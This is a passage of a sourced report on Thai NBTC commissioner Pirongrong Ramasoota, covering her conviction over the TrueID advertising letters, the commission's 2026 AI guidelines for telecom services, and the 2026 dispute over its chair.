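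In *Thailand's New AI Laws*, Chaiyaporn (2025) wrote in November that Thailand was close to adopting AI rules and predicted that enforcement would begin in 2026. It is unclear whether this has happened, or whether the government has begun work on the PDPA amendment that would let people object to automated decisions. The main change affecting speech has been the 24-hour takedown rule of July 2025, which gives platforms another reason to remove too much content.

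## Pirongrong as a regulator, and her public views on AI

In 2022, the year Pirongrong joined the NBTC, two large mobile operators, True Corporation and DTAC, sought to merge. She was one of two commissioners who opposed the merger, according to Prachatai, the online newspaper that was the focus of her case study on intermediary liability. Academics and consumer groups campaigned against the merger because they expected it to reduce competition and leave customers worse off. Neither Prachatai nor Thai PBS World's *Court ruling to imprison NBTC member a threat to consumer protection* (2025) gives her reasons or those of the majority, so it is unclear whether she shared the campaigners' concerns.

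The companies completed the merger in March 2023. The Thai Consumer Foundation and four other plaintiffs asked the Central Administrative Court to revoke the NBTC's decision, but the court ruled on September 26, 2025, that the commission was entitled to pass a resolution acknowledging the merger. The plaintiffs had 30 days to appeal, according to ContentAsia's *True-DTAC challenge fails; Thai court rejects consumer vs NBTC case* (2025).

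The ruling concerned the commission's powers and did not address whether customers had benefited. The Nation reported that in May 2026 members of parliament were still asking how well the NBTC had enforced the conditions of the merger. The merged company was supposed to cut its average service fees by 12%, maintain the quality of its service and open its network to smaller firms without networks of their own.

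### Advertisements on TrueID

True Digital Group, a subsidiary of True Corporation, runs TrueID, an over-the-top (OTT) service that delivers video over the open internet instead of a broadcast or cable network. In 2023, viewers complained to the NBTC that TrueID was inserting advertisements into free-to-air television channels.

Under the NBTC's must-carry rule, any platform it covers that relays a free-to-air channel has to pass it on unaltered and without added advertisements, so that all viewers in Thailand get the same access. But Thailand had hardly regulated OTT services, and it was unclear whether the commission had any authority over them.

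Pirongrong chaired two subcommittee meetings about the complaint. The NBTC then wrote to 127 holders of radio and television licences, reminding them of the must-carry rule and telling them to check the networks and platforms that carried their programmes. (Prachatai describes the recipients as 127 television channels.) The NBTC did not write to True Digital. This let the commission act through broadcasters, which it clearly regulated.

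Her responsibility for the letters was later disputed. Prachatai reports that she ordered them, and Thai PBS World reports that the acting deputy secretary-general signed them; both accounts may be correct.

True Digital took Pirongrong to court in March 2024, accusing her of dereliction of duty. It said the letters had damaged its reputation and business, although it had not received one. According to The Thaiger's *NBTC member corruption complaint thrown out*, the company also argued that the letters were unlawful and could harm a programme it was planning, and that she was biased. The letters could plausibly have hurt the company, since a broadcaster worried about breaking the rule might withdraw its channel from TrueID. Neither Prachatai nor Thai PBS World names a broadcaster that did so.

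The company also asked the court to suspend her from the NBTC during the case. The court refused because it saw no evidence that she was acting against True Digital, but said it might reconsider if that changed, according to Bangkok Post's *Court dismisses motion against NBTC*. Only the suspension request failed and the case continued, although The Thaiger reported that the whole complaint had ended.

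### The conviction and the objections to it

On February 6, 2025, the Central Criminal Court for Corruption and Misconduct Cases convicted Pirongrong of malfeasance in office under Section 157 of the Criminal Code. It sentenced her to two years in prison, without suspension.

The court had to decide whether she had used her position intending to harm True Digital. An NBTC witness testified that she had told staff to hurry the letters. She had also reportedly spoken of "toppling a giant", which the court took as a sign that she wanted to damage the company. The Nation's *NBTC commissioner jailed for abuse of authority against TrueID* (2025) gives the phrase as "topple a telecom giant", and Thai PBS World as "to defeat the giant". The court also found that she had falsified the minutes of a meeting and had no evidence to refute the company's claims.

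Pirongrong maintained she was only doing her duty by warning about platforms that put commercials into free-to-air broadcasts, according to the Bangkok Post's *Broadcast regulator given jail term over dispute with True*.

Prinya Thaewanarumitkul, director of the Law Centre at Thammasat University, doubted that the evidence met the requirements of Section 157. He said the prosecution must show that an official exercised official duties dishonestly. He pointed out that the deputy secretary-general had signed the letters, and said the court needed to weigh carefully what witnesses recalled of the meeting. He also questioned why approving the minutes would amount to forgery, and why someone trying to protect consumers should receive a two-year sentence without suspension. He called this a preliminary view because the court had not yet released the full verdict.

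The remark about a giant is weak evidence on its own, since a regulator might use such words about the ordinary work of enforcing a rule against a powerful company. The finding about the minutes is more serious, because a false official record would be hard to defend even if she meant to help consumers. The press accounts do not explain what the court thought was false, so the strength of that part of the case is hard to judge.

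Saree Aongsomwang, secretary-general of the Thailand Consumers Council, said that suing a commissioner would discourage others from protecting consumers. The student committee of Chulalongkorn's Faculty of Communication Arts feared that the case was a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP), a suit meant to intimidate critics or, in this case, a regulator. Sakon Waranyuwattana, a former chairman of Thailand's Trade Competition Commission, also compared the case to a SLAPP and worried that officials would hesitate to act in the public interest.

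The SLAPP label is debatable, since True Digital won at trial. But the case could deter other officials whatever the company's motive, because the commissioner who handled the complaint faced prison after the NBTC wrote to broadcasters about a rule.

The court granted her bail pending an appeal, on condition that she not leave Thailand. Prachatai reported that bail was set at 120,000 baht, while the Bangkok Post reported 300,000. Bail allowed her to remain a commissioner, and she was still acting as one in late 2026.

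A trial court convicted her and released her on bail so that she could appeal. A search of public sources found no ruling on the appeal as of early December 2026.

### The missing rules for internet television

While Pirongrong faced trial over her handling of advertisements on an OTT service, a viewer sued the NBTC and related officials for failing to regulate such services. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thai Court Accepts Case with Implications for OTT Television Services*, the viewer complained that operators could show ordinary television content while forcing people to watch advertisements before and during programmes. The Central Administrative Court declined to take the case, but the Supreme Administrative Court held that the administrative courts could hear it.

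Prinya thought the NBTC already had grounds to act. Thailand had no specific law on OTT services, but he cited Section 60 of the constitution, which requires the NBTC to prevent companies from exploiting consumers unfairly or burdening them unnecessarily. This general duty supports intervention but doesn't specify which advertisements a company may show.

The NBTC eventually concluded that it had authority over OTT services. In a House of Representatives debate on May 21, 2026, MPs from both government and opposition asked why this had taken years, according to The Nation. They linked weak oversight of OTT platforms to online fraud and scam channels. They also complained about high operating costs and an unfinished headquarters budgeted at 2.643 billion baht.

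The conclusion about authority over OTT services supports the view that Pirongrong's subcommittee was dealing with a proper matter for the commission. It would not by itself undo her conviction, which depended on her intentions and the minutes. Even with that authority, the commission would still have to decide what streaming companies must do, including whether to apply the must-carry rule to them in full.

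### Pirongrong and the NBTC on AI

Press coverage of the trial and the later board dispute contains no statement by Pirongrong about AI, whether on AI in newsrooms, deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or cooperation on AI within ASEAN. These articles are about other matters, so they don't show that she has never spoken about AI. Her speeches, interviews and columns, and the NBTC's papers, would be better places to look for her views.

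Her work on platforms does not establish her views on AI. For example, someone who thinks a web forum should not be legally liable for a user's post could hold almost any view on whether a broadcaster should label synthetic video. Her position on the must-carry rule is also weak evidence of how she would regulate an algorithm that recommends programmes.

On July 2, 2026, the NBTC released guidelines on how telecom companies should use AI. *Thailand Issues AI Guidelines for Telecom Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, attributes them to the commission and does not mention Pirongrong, so they are not evidence of her views or that she helped draft them.

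The guidelines are not binding. They apply only to how companies with telecom licences use AI in the services those licences cover. AI suppliers without a licence may still be affected, because telecom companies should write the suppliers' responsibilities into their contracts.

Under the NBTC's six principles, AI should comply with the law, ethics and international standards, and be fair, secure, transparent and reliable, with someone clearly accountable for the results. The NBTC also gives practical advice for each stage of a system's life, from design and data preparation to monitoring and retirement.

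Under the guidelines, a mobile company that wants a chatbot to handle billing complaints would first analyse the risks and check any outside supplier. It would then choose diverse and reliable training data, preferably test the system for bias, and check how it handles unexpected situations. It should protect customers' data with measures such as encryption and access controls, and keep records of the design so that staff can investigate if something goes wrong.

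The company should also tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot, offer to transfer them to a person and keep a channel open for complaints. It should warn them when the chatbot's recommendation, such as a more expensive plan, might affect their decision. Staff outside the IT department would also need to understand the risks, and a designated officer or committee would oversee the arrangement.

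This goes further on notice than the PDPA amendment that UNESCO's readiness report recommended, which would not require anyone to tell people that AI had made a decision. But the guidelines are non-binding, so they give customers no new legal rights. If the company wrongly refused a customer a refund and then declined their request for a human agent, it would be going against the guidelines, but the customer could not use them to compel it to provide one. Existing law on personal data, cybersecurity and telecom users' privacy still applies.

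The guidelines also leave out many of the AI issues closest to Pirongrong's field. They cover synthetic television presenters and streaming services' algorithms only where a telecom company uses AI as part of its licensed service. The NBTC would need separate rules for the rest, and within weeks its board was struggling to hold a meeting.

### The dispute over the NBTC's chair

On July 21, 2026, the committee that selects NBTC members ruled that the chair, Sarana Boonbaichaiyapruck, had been ineligible for his post. The committee found that Sarana, a doctor, had worked for hourly pay at Mahidol University's Ramathibodi Hospital medical faculty from January 8 to April 12, 2022. Bangkokbiznews, a Thai business news site, reported that the committee considered him an employee of a state agency, which the law forbids, and concluded that he had therefore given up his right to join the commission.

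Sarana had denied this the day before. According to Bangkokbiznews' *‘ประธาน กสทช.’ โต้ปมขาดคุณสมบัติ* (2026), he said he had resigned from his state job in 2022 and, while awaiting his royal appointment, had treated patients as an independent doctor because they had booked in advance.

Sarana continued to act as chair, and other commissioners refused to meet under him. A meeting on August 5 collapsed after Thanapan Raicharoen, an air force officer and the commissioner for radio broadcasting, said he would work with the remaining members but not with Sarana as chair. The headline of RYT9's *กสทช.เดือดล้มประชุมบอยคอตประธาน* (2026) includes a warning that continuing could breach Section 157, the provision under which the court had convicted Pirongrong. Bangkokbiznews reported that the prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said on August 11 that he had submitted Sarana's removal for royal approval.

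Pirongrong intervened publicly on September 4 with an urgent memorandum to the NBTC's secretary. She asked the office to arrange a meeting of the remaining commissioners that day or within the following week. Thairath Online's *“Pirongrong” Urgently Sends Letter to NBTC Secretary Demanding Meeting* (2026) sets out her argument:

- The Supreme Administrative Court had held on August 31 that the selection committee's ruling was final and took effect when Sarana received it on July 22.
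- No court had since suspended the ruling, so he could no longer act as chair.
- The law allows the remaining commissioners to continue if there are at least four of them, to avoid disrupting public services.

She added that unfinished business had been piling up for more than a month. The office did not put her proposed meeting on that day's schedule.

By September 25 the board had failed to meet 12 times and had 233 items pending, according to Bangkokbiznews' *เปิดช่อง ‘หมอสรณ’ อุทธรณ์คำสั่งศาลใน 30 วัน* (2026). By then the Central Administrative Court had dismissed Sarana's suit against the selection committee. On September 29 he took leave from a meeting planned for October 1 and 2 and suggested that the members choose someone else to preside, PostToday reported. This might have let the board work while his status remained unsettled. But the next day Pirongrong and fellow commissioner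 Supat Supachalasai sent another memorandum urging the office to hold the meeting and insisting that Sarana no longer had the power to call one, according to PostToday's *“พิรงรอง-ศุภัช” ทำบันทึกด่วน* (2026).

Some commissioners then held their own special meetings. In late October, Pirongrong, Supat and Thanapan said four of these were lawful and transparent and had a quorum, and denied ordering anyone to delete recordings. They said staff who had worked at the meetings faced threats of disciplinary action, and urged the office to carry out the resolutions, according to Bangkokbiznews' *3 กสทช.ยันประชุมชอบด้วยกฎหมาย* (2026).

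The Supreme Administrative Court largely supported their reading of the law on November 27, when it declined the selection committee's request to suspend Sarana while his appeal was pending. The court considered an order unnecessary because the committee's ruling was already in force, so he could not act as a commissioner or chair, and the remaining members could carry on without him.

In a statement on December 2, Sarana argued that the selection committee's task had ended once it chose the commissioners and that it had no power to stop him from working. He also said he would remain chair until a royal command removed him, Bangkokbiznews reported. The king had appointed him, and the law on the NBTC requires a royal command when a member leaves office.

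Earlier that day, three of the five commissioners at a special meeting had voted for Thanapan to act as chair. A legal advisory subcommittee had said that an acting chair could approve licences, issue regulations and supervise the office. Someone then formally objected to the vote, according to PostToday.

On December 6, PostToday also reported a critique of Sarana's position by Wat Tingsamit, a former senior judge of the Supreme Court. Wat pointed out that Sarana had not disobeyed the Supreme Administrative Court, since it had never ordered him to stop. But a pending appeal does not cancel a ruling in force, and Wat thought the lack of a royal command did not prove that Sarana still held his powers. On September 30, the selection committee had told Sarana to stop work within seven days or pay 50,000 baht for each day he continued.

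The courts' statements so far favour Pirongrong's side, but companies could still challenge the commission's decisions. If Sarana signed a new regulation, a company could argue that he was no longer chair. If Thanapan signed it, the company could cite the missing royal command and dispute the vote that appointed him. A streaming service facing expensive new duties would have good reason to bring such a challenge.

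Staff, who must carry out even unchallenged decisions, have been receiving conflicting instructions. The backlog was about 180 items in early December, according to a Bangkokbiznews headline. The special meetings may have made some progress, though this count may not be comparable with September's 233.

The commission can still publish advice such as its AI guidelines, but binding rules for AI or OTT services would need a board whose authority companies and staff accept. Television companies are also waiting to learn what will happen when their digital licences expire in 2029. The commission could change or be abolished before the dispute ends. In May, before the fight over the chair began, the digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, backed calls to dissolve or restructure the NBTC because it was too slow.
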